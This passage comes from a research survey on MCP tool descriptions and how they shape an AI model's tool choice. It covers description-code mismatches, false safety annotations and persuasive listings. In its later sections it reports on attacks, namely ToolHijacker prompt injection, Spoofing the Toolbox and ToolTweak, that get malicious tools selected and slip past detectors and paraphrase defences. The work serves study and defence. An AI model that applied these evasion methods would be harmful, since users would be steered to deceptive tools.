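The quality of a tool's documentation affects both whether a model picks the tool and how well it uses it. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini on ten types of server. They wrote versions of each description that were good or poor in one dimension, left the code unchanged and replaced the tools' names with random identifiers. Each type of server received 100 requests, ranging from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full file path.

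| Dimension | Selected when good | Selected when poor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

A clear statement of purpose mattered most for the shortest requests, where it made a difference of 14.2 points. For the most detailed requests, accuracy made the largest difference, 10 points, and the effect of completeness rose to 8.3 points. This is plausible because a user who supplies a file path and asks for particular settings gives the model more to match against the description.

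The accuracy result needs careful reading because the model could not see the code to check which description was true. It could respond only to wording that seemed precise, so a precise but false description might have done just as well.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers that do the same job. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet their standard and left the other four unchanged. The rewritten server received 72% of the selections on average, compared with the 20% it would get from an even split. Its share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

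The model favoured servers with well-written descriptions, but the researchers did not test whether those servers were faster or more reliable, or gave better results. The experiment provides no evidence that developers who write clearly also build sound tools, though careful developers may do both. Developers could also deliberately exploit the model's preference to promote their tools.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues did not report how often the model chose each server before the rewrite. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models often divide their choices unevenly between equivalent services, so the real starting point may have been well above or below 20%. The advantage would probably shrink if all five developers improved their descriptions, although users would still benefit from calls with fewer mistakes.

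Companies that build tools also report large effects. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) cites more than 20,000 tool evaluations by the vendor Arcade, in which description quality affected selection accuracy more than the tool's name did. In Arcade's nightly tests, rewording descriptions alone cut errors roughly tenfold. That is far more than Hasan and colleagues' gain of 5.85 points, but the two measure different things, since a model can choose the right tool and still fail at other steps in the task.

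### Why poor descriptions stay poor

Ordinary software tests rarely expose a bad description. As Tiwari points out, a developer who tests a tool by calling it has already chosen the tool, a choice a model would have to make itself. If the tool responds correctly, the test passes, even if no model would have picked it from its description.

Bug reports can miss problems in a similar way, because somebody has to notice a failure before reporting it. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found 407 reports about MCP itself among 3,282 bug reports from projects that provide MCP servers. They sorted these 407 into five categories of fault in the server's code, and the practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all five occur. They recommend, among other things, checking that responses have the expected form and that the server is configured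 correctly. Such checks catch faults that break a call, but a description that leads the model to a different tool may leave no failed call to report.

Skills have similar problems. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) examined 238 popular SKILL.md files, which hold a skill's name, description and instructions. The researchers drew up a list of 26 defects from published advice and used a model to check the files for them. Only one file had none, and the average file had 10.5.

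Many of these defects are missing extras that not every skill needs, such as a decision tree or a way to track progress. The detector was also imperfect, scoring 0.78 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Confusing descriptions, found in 32% of the files, and unclear names, found in 17%, bear directly on whether a model picks the right skill. Hong and colleagues did not measure how any of the defects affected an assistant's work.

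Their most useful evidence comes from following 142 published files that had changed at least once, through 1,199 versions between October 2025 and June 2026. Once a defect appeared, it rarely went away. The files' authors were still editing them, so a likelier reason than neglect alone is that nothing in their normal work drew attention to the wording.

### Do stronger models need less documentation?

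The available experiments can't settle whether stronger models need less help from tool descriptions. If they did, the models that did best with the original descriptions should have gained least from the new ones. GLM-4.5 had the highest starting score and gained only 0.6 points, but GPT-4.1 started ahead of Qwen3-Next and gained twice as much as Qwen3-Next did. Better descriptions may also make up for some difference in model size, since Qwen3-Next completed more tasks with its new descriptions than the much larger Qwen3-Coder did with the old ones.

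All four models date from 2025, and Wang and colleagues used only the older GPT-4o mini. Newer models still seem to depend on what developers write. When Li and colleagues tested 2026 models, adding an explanatory note to each tool's field removed the penalty for the name `recipient_id`.

How much a poor tool description matters probably depends on what it leaves out. A strong model can work out the purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search`, and it can often recover from an error by trying another date format. But it cannot know that one company's issue keys begin with "PROJ" or that a date range stops a day early unless it reads this in the definition or discovers it by using the tool. A wrong guess may mean just one extra call with a search tool, but the model may not get a second try with a tool that sends a payment or deletes a record.

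## How often does a tool do something its description does not say?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that about one tool in ten had a description that did not match its code. The most common mismatch was a description of something the code could not do. The figure covers only servers whose code is public. About half of the servers in the official registry run only on their developers' machines, so outsiders cannot compare their descriptions with their code.

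### What the protocol can check

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets software check the form of a tool call and its results. The server must validate the arguments it receives, and a developer can also publish an output schema for the results. In an example from the specification, a weather tool must return temperature and humidity as numbers and conditions as text. A server could satisfy this schema and still return wrong values, such as the same temperature for every city.

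Developers rarely write invalid tool schemas. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from one large group in the registry, JavaScript packages that run on the user's own computer. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal fault in its schema, though a tool with a valid schema can still have a false description.

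The protocol provides no way to check whether a tool's annotations are accurate. Its specification says that clients, the parts of an assistant that talk to servers, "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers", but it leaves each assistant's maker to decide which servers to trust.

Even a careful check of a server's tools goes out of date when the tools change. A server may also offer different tools to different logins, so a reviewer and a customer can see different lists. When the list changes, servers that support change notices should send one to each assistant that has requested them. But if a developer rewrites a tool's code without changing its definition, the list stays the same and no notice is required.

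Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive public registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software package or web address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but it is impossible to tell a routine move from a takeover using the registry's data.

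Rewritten descriptions are less common than the first figure suggests. Kraishan found them for 3,242 servers, about 15% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked 19,099 servers for 89 days, found that the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Neither study could measure changes to tool definitions, because the registry does not store them.

### A definition of inconsistency

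Shi and colleagues treat a tool *T* as a pair: *D*, the text the model sees, and *C*, the code. They call the tool inconsistent when

DCI(*T*) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Φ_claim is the function that *D* claims, and Φ_act is the function that *C* performs.
- Ψ_claim is the set of effects that *D* discloses, and Ψ_act is the set of effects that running *C* has.
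- ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not wholly contained in".

A tool is inconsistent if its function differs in any way from the one described, or if it has any effect that the text omits. A warning about a deletion that never happens is not an inconsistency, because only omitted effects count. *D* covers the name, input schema and description but not the annotations, so a tool with a false "read-only" label could still count as consistent.

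The paper illustrates seven subtypes with variations on one file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name." | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
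| Ambiguous function | "Process local files." | Searches by name |
| Heavy use of resources | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Change of state | "Search local files by name." | Opens the folder to every user of the machine, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

A tool can do its stated job perfectly and still be inconsistent with its description. The paper's opening example is a weather tool that returns the forecast but also saves the city in a history, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this information only to personalise later answers, but the extra behaviour is still an inconsistency because neither the user nor the model can learn of it from the description.

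The ambiguous subtype fits the formula less well. Shi and colleagues include the description "Process local files" because a reader cannot tell from it what the tool does, although it states nothing false. Their totals therefore include vague descriptions as well as false ones.

### How DCIChecker compares text with code

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker that applies the definition without running any tool. It works in four steps:

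1. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts the text that the model would see.
2. It collects the tool's main function, the developer's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network or changing files.
3. It gives the text and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two opposed prompts. The direct prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and the reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a subtype, if there is one, and the reasons for it.
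4. If the two answers agree, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, even only on the subtype, a third prompt weighs both sets of reasons against the code and decides.

The prompts are opposed because a model's verdict depends on how the question is worded. The model misses subtle mismatches when asked to confirm consistency and finds too many when asked to look for inconsistency. The researchers measured this on 400 real tools they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the program flagged.

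| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt alone | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt alone | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both prompts, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The third prompt was needed to settle 153 of the 400 cases. In a separate test on 280 faults that the team created deliberately, the full method caught nearly every example of six subtypes but only 26 of 40 ambiguous descriptions.

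DCIChecker's recall would probably be lower in ordinary use than the 97.5% measured in the test. The test used 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools in the full collection, and its recall would be nearer 83%. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the study's headline figure for inconsistent tools is somewhat low.

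### How many tools do not match

The team ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers in Guo and colleagues' marketplace collection. It found 1,907 tools (9.93%) inconsistent with their descriptions. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share was 11.2%. Allowing for missed cases and false alarms would raise it to about 13%.

Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects the other 24.8%. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4%. At least one case appeared in 775 servers (35%), but the 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60.3% of all cases. Some of this concentration may reflect server size, since a server with 50 tools is more likely to have three inconsistent ones than a server with five.

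These are some of the real cases the researchers inspected:

| The description | The code |
|---|---|
| Offers real-time local weather forecasts | Looks up currency exchange rates |
| Promises that the user must approve an order to a trading exchange | Submits the order without asking |
| "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." | Runs any database command, including ones that change records |
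| "Echo a message as a tool." | Repeats the message and adds a secret key from the server's settings |
| "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

The first fault would show up as soon as anyone used the tool. The others could go unnoticed for a long time because the user gets the expected result. The false promise of approval is especially risky because a model might submit an order assuming the user can still stop it.

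Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 servers with MCPDiff, a program that lists the functions in a server's code and checks how many of them the README file and similar documents mention. In 1,393 servers, nearly 14%, the documents mentioned less than 80% of the functions. Of the 19 servers with more than 10,000 GitHub stars, five fell below 80%, but none had a severe mismatch.

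This result does not confirm the one from DCIChecker, because a README is written mainly for people and the model works from the tool definitions. In one MCPDiff case, the documentation for a server for the trading service Longport omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. A person who read only the documentation would not know that the server could trade, but a model would probably infer it from the name `submit_order` in its tool list. MCPDiff also does not check for overclaiming, the most common fault in the DCIChecker study. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description, their version caught 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their hand-labelled set.

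Four general security scanners found even fewer, flagging between 5 and 50 of the same 197 tools. They look for dangerous code or suspicious text, and a tool that does something its description doesn't say may contain neither.

### Neglect and deceit

Source code shows what a tool does but not why its description differs. The trading tool's missing approval step could have been left unfinished or omitted to deceive users, but the danger to them is the same.

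The pattern looks more like neglect. Overclaiming often happens when a developer describes a planned feature and never builds it. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools shared their server's most common subtype of inconsistency, which would fit a developer who copies the same template or habit from tool to tool. Shi and colleagues also suspect that some descriptions are missing because developers do not know how the software uses the code comment that becomes the description, and so leave it out.

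Deceit is still possible in individual cases. Overclaiming has no downside for a developer and may win calls that would otherwise go to a more honest rival. A developer could also evade DCIChecker fairly easily by putting undisclosed behaviour in a separate package or having the tool download it after installation. The program does not read the code of outside libraries, and 43% of the calls at the edge of its search lead into one. So although the 9.93% is a fair guide to carelessness in public code, it is a poor guide to deliberate deception.

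Closed services are a bigger gap. By Afsar's count, 49.7% of the registry's 24,135 servers in August 2026 were available only as remote services, up from 42.6% less than six weeks earlier. Some of their developers publish source code, but a user cannot confirm that the service is running the published version.

### Are the annotations true?

Many developers do not set annotations. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of tools had none, and each server had labels on either all of its tools or none of them. Annotations are more common on remote servers. Of the 98,291 remote-server tools that *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted in the registry, 26% had no annotations. About 40% were labelled read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. Only 3.1% were labelled destructive.

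These counts show what developers declare, so checking the labels requires reading the code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and had two language models judge a selection of the tools, with a third model to resolve disagreements. They classed a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools (range 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server.

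A false label is worse than a missing one because it can switch off the confirmation prompt. A missing label does limited harm if the assistant follows the protocol's cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues paired their sampled destructive tools with 41 open-source assistants and developer kits. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive and the server asked for no confirmation. The rate was the same for the 25 finished applications alone, so it amounts to roughly one destructive tool in twenty. It rose to at least 10.6% when the team added destructive tools that its first automated search had missed.

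Not all of these labels are lies. Model Context Protocol's maintainers contrast destructive changes with ones that only add something, so a developer could reasonably call a tool that sends an email non-destructive. Yao and colleagues count such a tool as destructive. Two people who checked 60 of the models' judgements also found a few too harsh, such as one that treated renaming a project as destructive. A "read-only" label on a tool that sends email would be false under either definition.

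### Data collected and data disclosed

Undisclosed data collection is one form of the same problem, because the tool sends or keeps the user's data and its description omits this. The four behavioural annotations do not cover it. The "open world" label shows that a tool deals with outside parties, but not what it sends them or how long they keep it. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers were considering five proposals for new labels, including one on data sensitivity.

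*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 Actions, the tools inside customised versions of ChatGPT, and used a language model to identify the data each one requested. Nearly half collected five or more kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several asked for passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. The researchers then compared the requests with the developers' privacy policies. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected, and in most cases the policy did not mention the collection.

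Data that an Action's privacy policy omitted still appeared in its tool definition, because an Action had to list the data it requested in its input schema. The model could therefore see the request, but a user who checked the privacy policy, the normal place to look, would not find it.

A privacy policy can also disclose the collection of data that the tool does not need. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) calls data collection "unwanted" when an Action takes more than its described function requires. A weather tool needs a location, but if it also collects an email address and the reason for a trip, those two items are unwanted even if the policy mentions both. Whether data count as unwanted depends on who decides what the function needs, and a developer could argue that an email address is necessary for storm alerts.

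These figures for Actions date from 2024, and ChatGPT's current plugins work differently. For MCP servers, the DCIChecker study offers a partial measure, because it counts data leakage as one of three kinds of side effect. Side effects of all kinds were the main fault in about 470 tools, or 2.5% of the total, so leakage was the main fault in fewer. This is far below the share of Actions with poor disclosure, but the two studies measured different things. DCIChecker looks for code that sends data somewhere the description does not mention, while the study of Actions counted any collection that the privacy policy failed to explain. An MCP tool that openly sends a location to its developer's weather service would pass DCIChecker's test, whatever the developer did with the location afterwards.

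## Can a developer win more calls by rewording a listing?

In laboratory tests, developers can multiply a tool's share of calls by changing only its text. Clear writing produces some of this effect; servers that Wang, Li and colleagues rewrote took 72% of selections. Boasting works at least as well as useful detail, and attackers can use the same methods to get a harmful tool chosen.

### What one added sentence can do

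In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one suitable tool. For each request, they added a second copy of the tool, edited one copy's description and had models choose between the two. They tested every pair in both orders because order alone has a large effect. When both copies had the same text, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly for 80.2% of requests and the second for 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

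A copy counted as used if the model called it at least once with correct arguments and never with wrong ones. Each figure in the table is the edited copy's usage divided by the original's, so 1.00 means the edit made no difference.

| Edit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the tool the most effective one and urging the model to use it whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Stating that the tool is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
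| Lengthening the text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Adding "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Claiming over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Adding a usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Rewriting in a professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Adding a translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| All of these except tone and translation | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly for 75.6% of requests and the original for 6.2%. The edits didn't help users, because both copies did the same thing. GPT-4.1 handled about 80% of requests correctly and Qwen about 76%, regardless of the wording.

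This gives developers a poor incentive. Adding a usage example, which can help a model fill in a call, raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool by only 13%, while adding a sentence of pure assertion raised it more than sevenfold.

The advantage shrinks when a competitor also edits. In a larger set of tests, Faghih and colleagues compared the edits against each other on ten models. With GPT-4.1, the combined edit beat the original text by about eight to one, but beat a listing with only the assertive sentence by about two to one. Across all ten models, those two edits performed almost equally, at 38.3% and 36.8%.

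OpenAI's o4-mini, the only model in the group that the researchers describe as focused on reasoning, was the most sensitive to the assertive sentence. Averaged over all the competing edits, o4-mini used the tool with that sentence 17 times as often as the alternative.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to ignore such wording would be enough, because a description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of each tool's past performance, collected by a trusted third party or a shared system.

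### Automated rewording

A developer can test which words win more calls. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a tool's name and description, then told it what share of 100 requests the tool had won. The model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compare this to A/B testing, in which a company tries several versions of a page and keeps the most successful.

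They used real services in ten groups of five, as *BiasBusters* did, so an even split would give each tool 20%. For comparison, they added a fixed set of persuasive sentences, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, to each original description. As a defence, they had the model paraphrase every description in neutral language before it chose a tool.

| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Fixed sentences | Fixed sentences, paraphrased |
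|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.9% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

The fixed sentences won more calls than ToolTweak's automated text on every model except DeepSeek. After a defence paraphrased the tool descriptions, ToolTweak beat the fixed sentences on all six models. One likely reason is that the defence didn't change tool names, so ToolTweak's flattering new names stayed in place. Even a nearly meaningless difference between names can affect which tool a model chooses. When two tools were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2", Qwen2.5-7B chose the one ending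 in "1" in 72.6% of trials, averaged over both listing orders.

Sneh and colleagues also repeated the two-tool experiment of Faghih and colleagues. Without the defence, models called the edited tool up to 6.5 times as often as the original. After a neutral paraphrase, the split was nearly even, with the original called about 1.18 times as often as the edited tool. Neutral paraphrasing therefore removes most of the benefit of simple boasting, but a persistent developer can adapt. ToolTweak's share on DeepSeek was 59.7% when it was tuned against the defence and 48.6% when it was not.

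The ToolTweak figures are probably somewhat high, because they give each tool's best result over the ten rounds, and a winning text might do less well on new requests. But even with little information, the method reached about 60% on DeepSeek, where the rewriting model knew only its tool's usage figures and had not seen any rival tools or user requests.

### When the developer is an attacker

A developer seeking customers and an attacker with a harmful tool both need the model to choose their tool. An attacker also has to avoid suspicion and may know very little about the assistant.

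ToolHijacker, the method in Shi, Yuan and colleagues' *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), targets assistants that search a large catalogue before choosing a tool. The malicious listing has to appear in the search results and then be the one the model picks, however the user words the request. The attacker cannot see users' requests, the other tools, the search program or the model, so they prepare the listing's text using substitutes for them.

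In one test, the researchers prepared the text using Llama-3.3-70B and tried it on GPT-4o, which chose the malicious tool 96.43% of the time. One version of the attack still succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, a defence meant to stop models obeying planted text. Another defence measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text's words are to a language model. When set to flag fewer than 1% of honest listings, it missed 85.71% of the malicious ones from that version. Sneh and colleagues found that ToolTweak's text was on average more predictable than descriptions written by people, so a filter for odd wording would catch the wrong listings.

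In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) tried to produce text that neither software nor people would flag as suspicious. Their attacker imitates a legitimate tool and has no access to the target assistant. They compared their method with earlier ones on four models they had not used to prepare the text.

| Text | Average success | Highest detection rate by any of five detectors | Average suspicion rank (1 = most suspicious, 6 = least) |
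|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tool | n/a | n/a | 4.03 |
| Conspicuous instruction | 47.6% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Advertising-style rewording | 39.3% | 0.1% | 3.90 |
| ToolHijacker | 67.7% | 85.3% | 2.68 |
| *Spoofing the Toolbox* | 81.9% | 4.25% | 4.00 |

The new method's highest success rate was 92.13%, on GPT-5. When the researchers increased the number of tools on offer from 10 to 20, the rate on the model used to prepare the text fell from about 88% to 80%. People who saw one legitimate description beside the malicious ones ranked the new method's text and the legitimate one as almost equally suspicious.

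Each malicious tool competes with a legitimate tool that does the same job, so even a plain copy with no persuasive wording might win about half the time. Against that 50% baseline, a success rate of 82% is still a large advantage, but the conspicuous instruction and the advertising-style rewording may have gained nothing. Dai and colleagues did not upload any malicious tools to public catalogues, so their results do not cover the checks a directory might make on the developer or the code.

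### Praise on its own

In the experiments so far, an edit often changed several things at once, including a description's length and the facts it seemed to offer. Wang's *Advertising to Agents* isolates praise, meaning sales language that makes no checkable claim. Wang built each listing from up to four parts:

- a phrase of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool"
- a statement of what the tool does, the same in both listings
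- a specification that someone could check, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km"
- neutral filler, which keeps the two listings about equally long.

The model saw two listings that differed in one respect and had to call exactly one tool. Each trial ran in both orders.

Wang preregistered the main studies, setting the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The plan is a dated entry in Wang's own code repository, which is a weaker safeguard than an independent registry. Wang also set aside three kinds of job, such as data analysis, and ran them only once, after the study's own analysis was final.

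The main results cover two small models, GPT-5.4-nano on 11 kinds of job and GPT-5.4-mini on three. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each addition raised a tool's selection share.

| Added to the listing | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("world-class") | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with other developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of a happy result | +6 | +4 |
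| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

Adding all four kinds of praise raised the tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. On the sealed jobs, the gains were 35 and 31 points. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there, but those tests were too small to detect an effect below about 16 points.

A checkable specification did about as well as a single superlative. The models could not check either one, so they understandably gave the specification no extra weight. But this gives developers little reason to offer facts instead of praise. In an earlier exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to sales text made the result slightly worse for the developer, by two points.

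These results are provisional. Wang did not yet have ratings from the two people who are to judge, without knowing the results, whether any of the praise phrases make a checkable claim.

The evidence on other models is broader but weaker. In exploratory tests of five models, the share of trials won by a sales-heavy listing ranged from 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% with DeepSeek-V3. Those listings were also longer and included words that suggested better performance. Wang had chosen the jobs because earlier runs showed large effects, so the tests show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

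Order had a larger effect than praise. When the two listings were identical, both small models chose the first tool in roughly 86% of trials and the second in 14%, a gap of about 72 points. A developer usually cannot control the order but may be able to overcome it with praise. With nano, a tool with all four kinds of praise won 98% of trials from second place, compared with 76% for a plain listing in first place. With mini, the two did about equally well, at 82% and 86%.

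### When the praised tool cannot do the job

If two tools are equally good, praise in one tool's listing harms only the rival developer. Wang also tested pairs in which the praised tool could not do what the user asked.

When the weaker tool lacked the region or language the user needed, neither small model ever chose it, however strong the praise. But praise made both models more likely to choose a tool whose numerical limit was too small. Nano did so in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with all four kinds. Mini, which was tested on two of the four jobs, went from 0% to 21%.

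| Job | The task needs | Limit of the weaker tool | Nano, no praise | Nano, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File management | A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% | 80% |
| Web search | 15 sources | 5 results | 8% | 68% |
| Calendar booking | 40 attendees | 5 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Sending email | 120 recipients | 3 recipients | 0% | 20% |

File management accounts for most of the 16%, since nano chose the wrong file tool half the time even without any praise. The capable file tool stated its limit as 2 GB, so the model had to compare different units. In web search, the weaker tool's limit was fairly close to what the task needed. Wang suggests that these comparisons were harder than the email one, where both limits were far apart and in the same unit as the request. The study included too few jobs to establish the cause.

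This result deserves more caution than the 43-point effect. Wang separated numerical limits from other limits only after seeing the data. The preregistered test combined them and found a 13-point effect for nano. The praised listings were also longer, because this part used no filler to even out length. On the sealed jobs, however, the pattern held for nano, whose wrong choices rose from 5% to 31%, while mini made none.

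### Which remedies worked

Wang tested ways to reduce the effect by changing the listing's format and by giving the model a warning or label. In the format tests, the praised tool was always the one whose numerical limit was too small. The table shows how often each model chose the capable tool.

| What the model sees | Nano, four jobs | Mini, two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose, with praise | 49% | 79% |
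| Separate fields for capabilities and limits, with praise | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary prose, no praise | 84% | 100% |
| Separate fields, no praise | 88% | 100% |

Removing the praise from listings helped more than splitting them into separate fields. For nano, removing the praise but keeping ordinary prose raised the success rate from 49% to 84%, while using separate fields but keeping the praise raised it to 75%. For mini, removing the praise eliminated the errors, and separate fields made no clear difference. Separate fields also reduced nano's bias toward one position in the list from 71 points to 20.

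Wang tested the other remedies in exploratory experiments on three consumer tasks, measuring how often models chose the promoted tool. A "Sponsored" label reduced that share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models and barely changed it in DeepSeek-V3. Most models still chose the promoted tool most of the time. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reducing the share by 12 points.

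Wang concludes that catalogues should list each tool's limits in structured fields, keep sales text away from the model and randomise the order of tools. The catalogue seems the right place to act, because one catalogue may serve many assistants and the warning worked on only one of five models. Neutral paraphrasing, as in the ToolTweak study, would be one way to remove sales text automatically, and the catalogue could still show people the original.

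None of these changes would ensure that a listing is accurate. If praise no longer won calls, a developer could still enter a false recipient limit in a structured field, which would give the model even less evidence that the claim was false. Claiming functions that the code lacks was already the most common mismatch in the DCIChecker study. Someone would have to test the figures, and Wang did not examine how to do this.

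### What a reworded listing is worth

Suppose two equally good tools compete for 100,000 requests and each call earns its developer one cent. At first, each tool gets 50,000 calls and earns $500. Developer A then rewrites their tool's description so that the model chooses it ten times as often as the other. This effect is slightly smaller than that of the combined edit in the first experiment by Faghih and colleagues.

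Developer A's tool now gets ten-elevenths of the calls, or about 90,900. The edit has moved about 40,900 calls, worth $409, from Developer B to Developer A. Developer B can restore the even split by copying the edit.

| Developer A's earnings | B keeps plain text | B adds praise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps plain text | $500 | $91 |
| A adds praise | $909 | $500 |

A earns $409 more by adding praise whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. If both add praise, each still earns $500, minus the cost of writing and testing the text. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had.

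Wang applies the same reasoning to the measured effects. If praise makes the odds of being chosen *κ* times higher, a developer with one equal rival should add it as long as the cost is below this fraction of normal earnings:

(*κ* − 1) / (*κ* + 1)

Wang estimates *κ* at about 10 for mini and 23 for nano, which gives gains of 0.82 and 0.92 times normal earnings. In the example, where normal earnings are $500, praise adds $409 with mini whatever the rival does, so a developer could rationally spend up to that much on it. Adding a sentence costs almost nothing, so developers have little reason to stop unless the catalogue removes the benefit.

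A plain description is riskier when a tool has more competitors. If five equal tools share the 100,000 requests, each normally gets 20,000 calls. If the other four add praise that makes their odds ten times higher, the tool with the plain description gets one call in 41, or about 2,400. This assumes the effect measured with two tools also holds with five. In Wang's exploratory tests with five tools, three models picked the tool with the sales-heavy description every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 47% of the time.

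Users lose when the edit draws calls to a worse tool. Suppose A's tool fails on 10% of calls and B's on 2%. If 100,000 calls are split evenly, 6,000 fail. After A's edit, about 9,270 fail, although neither tool has changed.

The example applies only where both tools are available to the model. A ChatGPT user normally has to connect a plugin before the model can call it, and many people will have only one plugin for a job. Competition over wording matters more where an assistant searches a large shared catalogue or suggests plugins the user has not connected.

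Few developers on ChatGPT will earn a cent directly from each call, because OpenAI currently lets plugins sell only physical goods and bars them from showing advertisements. A call can still be worth a cent on average, for example to a shop that makes $2 on each order and gets one order from every 200 calls.

### What the platform rewards

Under OpenAI's plugin rules, a plugin with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for better directory placement or for proactive suggestions, in which ChatGPT brings up a plugin unprompted. OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that apps which "resonate with users" might be featured or recommended.

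This could make a small advantage in wording grow. If more calls count as evidence of utility, a persuasive description could improve a tool's placement, which would bring it more users and more calls. A good measure of satisfaction would counter this, because a heavily used but poor tool would score badly. The rules define neither utility nor satisfaction. Anthropic's ranking of connectors by usage carries a similar risk if it counts calls.

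OpenAI also encourages honest developers to refine their wording. In its guide, it tells them to treat a tool's text "like product copy", test it on sample requests and review call statistics every week. This is much the same cycle as ToolTweak's, but with a different goal. OpenAI advises developers to first stop the model from calling the tool for unsuitable requests, and only then look for small gains in reach. Its rules prohibit text that steers the model towards one plugin over another.

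Developers know little about how OpenAI decides which apps to show. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appears to work for the company describes the directory listings as "fairly manual" and says OpenAI is experimenting with fair ways to bring up apps. One developer estimates that about five million people a week make requests that closely match their app's description, but reports only about 50 users a day. Others report almost no traffic and ask OpenAI to publish its criteria. These complaints come from a self-selected group, but they suggest that for a plugin few people have connected, placement and suggestions may matter far more than wording.

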